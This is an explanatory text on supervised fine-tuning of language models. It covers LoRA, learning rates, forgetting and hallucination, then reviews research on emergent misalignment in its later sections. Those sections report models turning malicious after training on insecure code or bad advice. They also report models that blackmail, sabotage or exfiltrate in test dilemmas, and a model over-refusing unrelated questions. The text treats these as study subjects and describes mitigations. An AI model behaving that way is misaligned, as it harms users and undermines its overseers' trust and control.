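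A few demonstrations can be enough to change how a model responds. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can turn a base model into one that follows instructions. Fine-tuning can require very little information if the model already has the ability, but teaching it a thousand unrelated facts requires examples that contain all of them. To decide whether to pay for more data, a developer can train on increasing fractions of the existing data and check whether the held-out score is still rising.

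Training has its strongest effect on inputs similar to the examples, so the examples should be varied. If every demonstration is a short request in English, the held-out examples should include long requests and other languages so that the developer can see how the model handles them. If users should get varied answers, the answers in the demonstrations need to vary too. Answers written by another model are cheap, but training on them can damage abilities the model already had. For hard problems, developers often include the worked steps in the answer.

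The proportion of each label in the training data also affects the model. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one relevant and one irrelevant passage for each of 5,000 queries. This balance gives the model many examples of both labels. But most passages in a real search are irrelevant, so a model trained this way may label too many of them relevant. This does little harm if the scores are only used to rank passages, as in Choi's main test, but it matters if someone reads them as probabilities.

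### All the weights or an adapter

Full fine-tuning trains every weight. A LoRA adapter keeps a weight matrix W fixed and uses

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

in its place. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r, called the rank, is usually small, and α is a fixed scale. With a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million. B normally starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins.

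Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning per training pass. LoRA also needs far less memory, and its adapters are easier to handle because one server can keep many of them for the same model.

The AI company compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate separately in each condition. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA lowered the loss as fast as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank LoRA did too at first, but then its loss fell more slowly, starting at a point that depended on the rank.

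LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the adapter had enough capacity for the data and covered the feed-forward networks (the second network in each block), which contain most of the weights. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with as many trained weights. In some runs, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity by training adapters to memorise random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn instead. On a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained weight and a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40. Among adapters with about 37,000 weights each, one on the feed-forward networks stored 3.06 bits per weight and one on attention stored 2.03. A soft prompt of about the same size stored only 0.19, which fits the earlier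 evidence that trained prefixes struggle to add new material. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and these figures were still rising when training ended.

These figures allow a rough check of an adapter's capacity before training. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 44 million weights, which can store about 88 million bits at 2 bits each. Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical loss at about 1 bit per token, so such an adapter could memorise roughly 175,000 answers of 500 tokens. Learning a general pattern should take less capacity than memorising every answer, so many fine-tuning datasets are well within the limit. *Bits That Count* finds that measured capacity limits predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

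Memorisation is a risk if the training data are private. When Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the training answers, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secrets' bits. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, stored none, because the model rarely wrote the secrets in its own answers and so got no reward for them. A published adapter may therefore reveal some of its training data.

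LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same loss and still produce different models. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways. Thinking Machines Lab compared its supervised runs by loss rather than by sampled answers, so a developer who switches methods should retest the outputs, including on unrelated tasks.

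### Learning rate and epochs

Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of fewer than about 100 steps. The lab has no adequate theoretical explanation for the factor of 10.

A badly chosen learning rate can make LoRA look worse than it is. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning scored 84.6% at recognising unsafe prompts and LoRA scored 82.6%, both at learning rates fixed in advance. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower than it did at its best rate, which is more than the gap between the methods, while full fine-tuning lost only 0.2 points. The best rate for each method was a quarter of the one fixed in advance, so the two best rates still differed by a factor of 10.

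The same problem affects research on proposed improvements to LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that 46 of 64 earlier papers reported results at a fixed learning rate. The researchers searched for the best rate for plain LoRA and nine variants, on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The methods' best scores differed by at most one or two percentage points, although their best rates sometimes differed tenfold. For most projects, trying several learning rates with plain LoRA is probably a better use of time than trying several variants.

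An epoch is one pass through the training data. Thinking Machines Lab used one epoch in its main runs and Choi used three. More epochs give the model more chances to learn rare examples, but also to memorise them. Ren and Sutherland's results show that the model can also become less likely to produce paraphrases of the training responses. The number of epochs and the learning rate partly substitute for each other, so developers should tune them together. Saving the model several times during a run lets them choose the best version without retraining.

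### Where the change sits in the network

Zhao and colleagues compared base models with their supervised fine-tuned versions, using Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed a score that equals 1 if the pattern of similarities among the inputs is the same before and after tuning. In the 32B model, this score stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. When they fine-tuned models themselves, the attention weights also changed most near the output. In the 13B model, they changed by about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last.

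Measurements at a late layer include the effects of every change before it, so small early changes can add up. Experiments that trained only part of the network suggest that fine-tuning does not work mainly through the last layers. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five segments and put LoRA adapters on some of them, keeping the total number of trained weights nearly constant. With the 7B model, an adapter on one inner segment reached 37.5% on school mathematics, compared with 28% for adapters on every layer. With the 1B model, an adapter on the last segment alone reached 13.5%, compared with 19% for adapters on every layer.

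The case for training only the middle layers is weaker. The best placement led by only three points for the 13B and 32B models, and the segments it covered varied by model. A developer would need to run a separate learning-rate search for each placement before relying on such a lead, because LoRA depends so much on the learning rate. Replacing blocks of layers in one version with those from the other changed scores by only 0.001 to 0.003 in the team's main example. Thinking Machines Lab's advice to adapt all layers doesn't settle the question, because its tests compared types of weight matrix rather than layer depths.

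Cosine similarity, another measure of internal change, can miss much of it. It compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when the directions are the same. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because the large first number dominates. Without that number, the similarity is 0.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. Chopra fine-tuned the model separately on four tasks and compared its internal vectors with the original model's at three depths. Their cosine similarity never fell below 0.96. He then passed the vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. When the model was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows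 from another, the similarity between its features and the original model's was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22 of 26.

High cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning left a model unchanged. The lower figure is harder to interpret. Google trained the autoencoder on the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one badly, and random changes of the same size might also have disturbed many features. Testing such random changes would help distinguish their effect from that of fine-tuning.

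Chopra also reports that training disrupted unrelated features. After the sentence task, programming features made up 40% of the most disrupted features at layer 22, but that is only four out of ten. He argues that safety training acts unusually early in the network because he counted 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. His method collects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by similarity, the features changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7 after safety training, as they did for the other tasks.

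### Sensitivity to the wording of instructions

Developers often fine-tune with one fixed instruction, but users may phrase the same request differently. Choi tested whether fine-tuning on a single instruction makes the wording matter less. He ranked passages by how much more likely a model was to output "Relevant" than "Irrelevant", then gave the top ten a score from 0 to 1. He measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of this score across ten paraphrased instructions, none used in training.

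| Model | Before | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Fine-tuning cut the two smaller models' sensitivity to prompt wording by 54% to 71%. A model that has learned the task from examples depends less on how the instruction describes it. Most of the reduction came from gains on the worst wordings. With the short training instruction, the smallest model's score on its worst wording rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while its score on the best one rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

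The 8B model had less sensitivity to lose, and neither of its changes was statistically reliable. However, the difference between the two training instructions was reliable and had the same direction in all three training runs. Gemma showed a weaker, unreliable difference in the same direction, and Mistral showed none. Because the training instructions differed in both length and detail, we can't tell which feature mattered. Choi also used one LoRA learning rate for every model, and searching for the best rate for each model separately might change the results for the larger ones.

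The scoring method can affect the conclusion here too, as Hua and colleagues found for prompts. When Choi let the 8B model write its answer on a shopping task, its sensitivity to wording seemed to rise after fine-tuning, from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171. When he compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Over 99% of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the difference. A developer should therefore test several wordings with the scoring method the finished system will use. If the wording still matters, a sensible next step is to vary the instruction during training, as earlier methods cited by Choi do to make models less dependent on one prompt.

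## Unwanted changes that fine-tuning brings

Fine-tuning changes the weights a model uses for every request, so it can raise the model's score on the trained task while making its answers on other tasks worse. A developer who tests only the trained task won't notice. The damage depends largely on how much the example answers differ from what the model would have written itself.

### Forgetting other skills

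Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with either SFT or the RL method GRPO. They tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. With RL, the benchmark scores hardly changed as the model improved at its new task. They fell far more with SFT for the same improvement, especially when the new task was mathematics.

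The best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), measured on inputs from the new task. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%.

The small network had to recognise whether a pictured digit was even or odd, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it gives "4" a probability of 40%, "8" 10%, and the odd digits 50% in total. RL rewards both even answers as often as the network produces them, so it tends to keep their 4-to-1 ratio and leads towards 80% for "4" and 20% for "8". An SFT dataset might instead label every such picture "8". Both solutions are always correct, but KL(new ‖ old) is 1 bit with RL and 3.3 bits with SFT.

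More generally, let p be the original distribution, s its probability of a correct answer, and q any distribution over correct answers only. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/s) + KL(q ‖ p_correct)

where p_correct is p restricted to the correct answers and scaled up to sum to 1. The smallest possible divergence is log(1/s), which requires keeping the correct answers in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest correct solution the model can represent. Their theorem concerns KL(new ‖ old) rather than the best predictor, KL(old ‖ new), but in the small network it predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.

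A model can forget as little with SFT as with RL if the SFT examples are close to its original outputs. A small network trained on the correct labels closest to its original outputs forgot even less than it did with RL.

Lai and colleagues independently found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and attributed this to RL's use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did, while a method that used wrong answers from another model preserved them about as poorly as SFT. This experiment is close to the control missing from Huan and colleagues' comparison of SFT and RL. It suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the training method.

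*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the damage from SFT with similar results on the new task, though it doesn't always remove the damage completely. The learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap in forgetting between SFT and RL in *RL's Razor*, because that paper compared the best trade-offs each method achieved across many settings.

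Testing the model on a fixed set of unrelated tasks before and after training will reveal forgetting. A developer can also track the KL divergence on the new task during training, which needs no data from old tasks. If the divergence rises quickly, the developer can lower the learning rate or train on the model's own correct answers. Nobody has established why this divergence predicts forgetting, or whether it does in the largest models.

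### Demonstrations written by another model

Developers often have a stronger model write the demonstrations, and training on these can damage skills unrelated to their content. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried to make Qwen3-32B less self-interested by training it on 9,963 examples, written by Claude Opus, that applied a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of questions. They measured misbehaviour as the average rate of murder and exfiltration (unauthorised copying of data out of a system) in fictional scenarios, and general ability as accuracy on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

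| Training data | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's examples | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's examples, ignoring the 5% of tokens Qwen found most surprising | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen's own answers on the same theme | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's examples, then Qwen's answers to ordinary requests | 71% | 41% |
| Claude's examples mixed with Qwen's answers to ordinary requests | 69% | 4% |

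Some of the lost accuracy came from responses that ran on without reaching a final answer. In a run that trained all the weights, about 71% of responses contained a final answer, down from 98% before training. Allowing longer responses did not help. The trained models were also less accurate than the original on the questions they finished.

Mixing 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests into the training data, about 23% of the examples, prevented most of the damage. Adding such answers after the main training instead restored accuracy but erased the intended behaviour. When another Claude model, Sonnet, answered the same requests instead of Qwen, accuracy was only 39%, though this comparison used a single training run.

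The two researchers also had different models rewrite the same training answers for a smaller Qwen model. Training on a larger Qwen model's rewrites preserved GPQA accuracy about as well as training on the small model's own, while rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it more. The loss was greater when the small model assigned the text a lower probability, and it did not depend on how capable the rewriting model was. But GPT-4.1's rewrites also taught the intended behaviour more strongly than the small model's own did. A developer may therefore have to accept less of the new behaviour to retain existing skills, or mix the two kinds of data as in the table's last row.

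GPQA may overstate how general the damage is. On a 400-question sample of MMLU, the smaller model showed no clear difference between the two sources of text. Developers should check accuracy and the share of responses that reach an answer on several kinds of tasks.

### Losing the reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace between special markers before they answer. Ordinary training data often contains no such trace, so a model lowers its loss by leaving the trace out. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry answers that included explanations but no separate trace. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a complete, non-empty trace fell to 0%. Their accuracy still rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only the answers would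 have seen an improvement.

The loss of reasoning traces did more harm on school mathematics. Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for 60% of the questions and answered 98% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy was 80%, which implies that it answered only about 53% of the other questions correctly. These figures suggest, but don't prove, that the model could still reason well but did so less often, since the questions on which it kept reasoning may have been easier.

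The remedy is to insert an empty reasoning block in each training example and leave it out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. For three of the four models, this preserved far more traces on the chemistry task, though Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked at only 44% to 47%, compared with 55% when GPT-5 mini had written traces for the training data. The fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, often left its traces unfinished whichever remedy was used. On school mathematics, it completed only 22% of its traces after training on GPT-5 mini's, compared with 69% when the empty blocks were left out of the loss.

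The default format for examples without reasoning did not reliably preserve a model's reasoning traces. A Llama model lost all its traces on chemistry with its default format, which omits the reasoning block, but kept 71% of them with an empty block that counted towards the loss. For Qwen3-8B, omitting the block worked better on school mathematics. Developers should therefore compare formats in a short trial run and track both accuracy and how often the model writes a complete trace.

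### False statements after training on new facts

If an example contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model can lower its loss by learning the fact. It can also become more willing to give specific answers without knowing them. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) varied the share of training questions that a model could not already answer. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more false answers to questions about facts it had known before.

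Fine-tuning can make a model guess where it used to respond "I don't know", and accuracy alone can hide this change. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60% of a set of questions, responds "I don't know" to 30%, and guesses on the other 10%, with one guess in twenty correct. It answers 60.5% of the questions correctly and 9.5% incorrectly. If training makes it guess on the 30% too, with the same success rate, it answers 62% correctly and 38% incorrectly. Its accuracy rises slightly, but its false answers quadruple. A good test therefore includes questions the model can't answer, such as questions about invented people, and counts false answers separately from "I don't know" responses.

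Later work suggests that the format of new facts also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on the contents of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, written either as documents or as questions and answers. With every kind of document they tried, models trained on the documents did better on tests of recall and made-up information than models trained on the question-and-answer version. The researchers suggest that answers full of unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant makes things up on that topic.

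A developer can find the facts a model doesn't know by sampling several answers to each training question before fine-tuning. It is safest to supply these facts in the prompt or teach them through documents. If they must stay in the training set as answers, stopping training early limits the damage because the model learns the familiar examples first.

### Less varied answers

Training on only one recorded answer per input can make a model favour a few answers where many would be equally good. Suppose a request has ten equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 10%, so its loss on any one of them is 2.30 nats. If training raises the recorded answer to 91% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the loss on that example falls to 0.09 nats. But on similar held-out requests, where the model favours one answer just as strongly, that answer will match the recorded one only a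 tenth of the time, and the average loss will be 4.15 nats. The narrowing can therefore show up as a rise in held-out loss, but a score for answer quality may not change, because every answer is still good.

A style learned from one kind of request can also spread to others. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions whose answers were single names or terms. The model's answers to general requests then averaged 17 words. An altered training method, explained below, raised this average to 187 words and kept the factual answers at two words.

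Developers can check for lost variety by drawing many answers to the same open-ended requests before and after training, at the same temperature, and counting the distinct ones. If the number falls, they can add several different answers per request to the training data and stop training earlier. Fine-tuning can also make answers more varied, as Baldelli and colleagues' training on random numbers did for requests such as naming a random city.

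### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they named emergent misalignment. Presenting the insecure code as educational material in the training data largely prevented the effect. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice.

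Measurements of emergent misalignment depend heavily on how answers are scored. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual rule, in which another language model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the resulting rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. Zhao and colleagues' training on short factual answers shows how this could happen. The training data contained no bad advice, yet the model's average alignment score on general questions was only 59, compared with 83 under an altered training method that kept its answers longer.

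Researchers should therefore read a sample of the answers and compare the fine-tuned model with one trained on harmless data of the same format and length. But the effect is unlikely to be entirely a scoring error, because researchers can reduce or produce it by intervening on the models' internals.

### Shared features

One explanation is that different kinds of bad behaviour depend on some of the same features inside the model. If bad financial advice and cruelty towards users both depend on a feature that represents a malicious character, training on bad financial advice that strengthens this feature will also encourage cruelty. In Ren and Sutherland's approximation, the term K would be large for the two kinds of request even though their topics are unrelated.

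Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal features before and after such training. They found several features for misaligned characters. One, for a toxic character, controlled the effect most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other features became less active, and that reactivating some of them made the models behave well again. The change therefore seems to involve both a stronger bad character and a weaker helpful one.

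In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed weights to test whether misalignment spreads through shared parts of the model. They estimated how much each weight contributed to a misaligned model's answers, excluded the weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set a small number of the rest to zero in the original model. When they fine-tuned this model on bad advice, it still learned to give such advice but showed less misalignment on other topics. Removing weights found with one kind of bad advice often reduced the spread from another kind too, while removing random weights had no such effect. This is good evidence that the spread depends on shared weights, but it doesn't show that those weights are enough to cause it.

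*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tests that more directly by taking an internal direction associated with a misaligned character from one model and adding it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time. The direction can therefore cause some of the effect, but this rate is too low to suggest that it explains all of it.

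The effects of fine-tuning may also depend on how much a model's internal vectors for different prompts overlap. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the more the vectors for training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. They also used a model's internal vectors from before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on a question afterward, and these predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation. This evidence is correlational and comes from analyzing one layer at a time.

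### Binding to the chat template

Zhao and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the chat template, which is the fixed text that software puts around a user's request. Every training example contains the same template, so a model could lower its loss by linking the bad answers to the template instead of the topic. Every later conversation also contains that template.

A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the tokens before the user's request, called the prefix, have the same internal vectors whatever the user asks. If fine-tuning changes these vectors in a way that favours bad answers, the change will affect every request.

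The researchers fine-tuned two models on bad financial advice and asked them general questions. For each question, they replaced ten tokens in one part of the input with similar tokens, repeated this ten times, and averaged the alignment scores.

| Model | No replacement | In the prefix | In the user's request | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 73.2 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8 | 65.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 |

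In a more direct test, the text stayed the same, but the prefix's attention vectors were replaced with those from the model before fine-tuning. The scores rose to 86.5 for Qwen and 90.4 for Llama. Llama's score on financial questions also rose, from 22.8 to 70.0, so the prefix's fine-tuned vectors produced much of the training's intended effect as well as its unintended spread.

The tokens that carry the misalignment vary between models. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the prefix did not help, but restoring the template tokens after the request did. Misalignment could also emerge when the researchers removed the prefix, and the template tokens then appeared to carry it.

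This explanation led to TReFT, a training method that penalizes changes to the attention vectors of the template tokens. After training on bad legal advice, Llama scored 85.6 on general questions with TReFT, compared with 47.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.1 when the researchers mixed in good answers on other topics. The TReFT model still gave bad legal advice, though somewhat less consistently. The method also helps with ordinary business rules. A model trained to refuse financial questions also refused 91% of unrelated ones, and TReFT reduced this to 47%. That is still far too many for most uses, so developers should test any topic-specific rule on other topics.

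The two explanations are compatible. The template may determine when the change takes effect, and the shared features may determine what the change is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias in the prefix may correspond to a character. But binding to the template during training can't be the only route to broad misalignment. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can also produce it, and a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. In the Bayesian account of demonstrations, bad answers on one topic are evidence of a writer who would behave badly on others.

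### Reversing or preventing the spread

A little good data may reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues restored alignment by fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment also seemed almost immediate at first, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. A developer who relies on this remedy should match the lengths and test the model again after any further training.

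Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the spread. The developer adds a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removes it afterwards. Because the bad answers in the training data fit this instruction, training on them is less likely to make the model malicious in general.

Part of the reason is the size of the gradient. Suppose, for simplicity, that an insecure line of code is a single token, and that the model gives it a probability of 2% by default and 60% after the malicious prompt. As in the earlier example of a gradient step, the push on the line's logit is 0.98 without the prompt and 0.40 with it. The prompt already produces much of the behaviour, so the weights need to change less. What the model does learn may also depend on the prompt being present.

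*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt showed no emergent misalignment under a neutral system prompt or no system prompt. But the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the misalignment, and system prompts about writing code brought out some of it, even one that asked for secure code. The method therefore makes the behaviour depend on the prompt rather than removing it, so a developer needs to test for it with prompts similar to the one used in training.

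An inoculation prompt has to produce the unwanted behaviour to work well. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. Developers can therefore compare candidate prompts without training a model on each one. Safety training can stop a prompt from producing the behaviour, because models may refuse a harmful instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), many prompts failed to bring out the bad behaviour, and the best of ten rephrasings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

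### Good behaviour that spreads

Fine-tuning on good behaviour can change a model less than developers would like. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 responses to similar dilemmas in which Claude had behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Claude would have given most of these responses anyway, which may be why the training had so little effect.

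The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that led Claude to discuss its values and reasons. Training on these responses with the instructions removed lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

A very different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In it, the user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the quality of the explanations mattered more than the topic. The advice data also improved behaviour on a broader automated assessment, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned to pass the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not produce such an improvement on held-out audits.

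De la Fuente and Conmy tried a small version of the same idea. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then counted how often it boxed answers to other kinds of questions. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10% of them. When each training answer also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But when the added sentence was a neutral one saying that the question was part of a larger set, it still boxed 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. The stated reason clearly helps, but some of the benefit may come from having any fixed sentence in the answers.

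Desired behaviour can also fade. In the impermanence experiment, further training on harmless examples undid up to 88% of the reduction in misbehaviour. It undid at most 39% in a version first trained on documents about the philosophy, though each figure comes from a single run.

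## The same material in the prompt or in the weights

A developer can put worked examples, a style guide or a list of facts in the prompt for every request, or train the model on the same text. Training tends to make better use of the material when users want more outputs like the examples, while prompting tends to work better when they want conclusions that the material only implies. Training also has side effects, which are one reason to leave new material in the prompt.

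### What makes a comparison fair

Published comparisons disagree partly because many gave one method an advantage. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, list studies that gave the two methods models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples, or that fine-tuned for a single epoch. In a fair comparison, both methods get the same data, each runs at its best settings, and the score measures the same thing for both.

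The average loss on new examples fails the last condition. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a loss of 0.9 nats per token on grammatical strings and 1.3 on ungrammatical ones, while a prompted model has a loss of 0.7 on both. The prompted model has the lower loss on grammatical strings, but its loss doesn't distinguish them from ungrammatical ones. Ghosh and colleagues therefore measure the chance that a model assigns a lower loss to a random grammatical string than to a random ungrammatical one. This measure, called AUC ("area under the curve"), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

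Equal compute is harder to arrange, since fine-tuning costs most before the first request and a long prompt costs something with every request.

### Reversed facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either put invented facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. They used invented facts so that the answers couldn't come from pretraining.

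One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the training examples, each test celebrity's name always came before the description, but the test gave the description and scored four possible names. Accuracy was near its ceiling with the dataset in the prompt and near zero after plain fine-tuning.

Researchers call this failure of fine-tuning the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that the reversed statement has to be a valid inverse of the original. "Dogs are mammals" implies that mammals include dogs, but not that mammals are dogs.

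A score near zero is below the 25% that guessing among four names would give, because the fine-tuned model consistently preferred wrong names that it had learned to produce in training. The multiple-choice format therefore lowered the score, but it didn't cause the failure. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) instead required the exact name on the same dataset, and plain fine-tuning still failed, even when the model had several attempts.

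The training loss suggests why. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the model never has to produce A after B, so no gradient directly raises that probability. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with a training method that hides parts of a sentence and has the model restore them. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters trained this way reached 45% accuracy on reversed celebrity facts, up from almost 0% with ordinary training. When the researchers never hid the names, accuracy fell to 0%.

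Even in the successful models, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. The tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to have stored the reverse, because attention can link the description in the question to the same description in the prompt, and to the name beside it.

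### Conclusions from many facts

The prompt had a smaller advantage on Lampinen and colleagues' other datasets. On reversals of nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the prompt did better than fine-tuning, but by less than with the celebrities. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the prompt much less effective, so unfamiliar words may make a long prompt harder to use. On syllogisms, which combine two statements into a conclusion, fine-tuning did better than chance, and the prompt did much better than fine-tuning.

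The richest dataset had 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Plain fine-tuning got some reversals right on this dataset, and the researchers suggest that related facts may have helped. For example, if the documents state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can also use the wings to infer that eagles are a type of bird. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better for reversals and syllogisms, but both methods struggled with held-out categories, for which the training data gave only the parent category.

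For the largest datasets in these tests, the researchers fine-tuned on all the documents but put only an eighth of them in the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. The documents repeated many facts, but the prompt may have lacked some that were in the fine-tuning data. The advantage of prompting also depended on the model. A smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the prompt than with plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

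Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers added inferences to the training data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse single sentences, and also had it read all the documents together and write out what followed from each. Training on this text along with the original documents brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to what the model achieved with the documents in its prompt, and on many other tests accuracy was higher than with the prompt. The added text contained no new information about the invented world, but it stated conclusions that the documents only implied, so the model was trained on them directly.

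Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences also helped. If a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the second produces only a small gradient.

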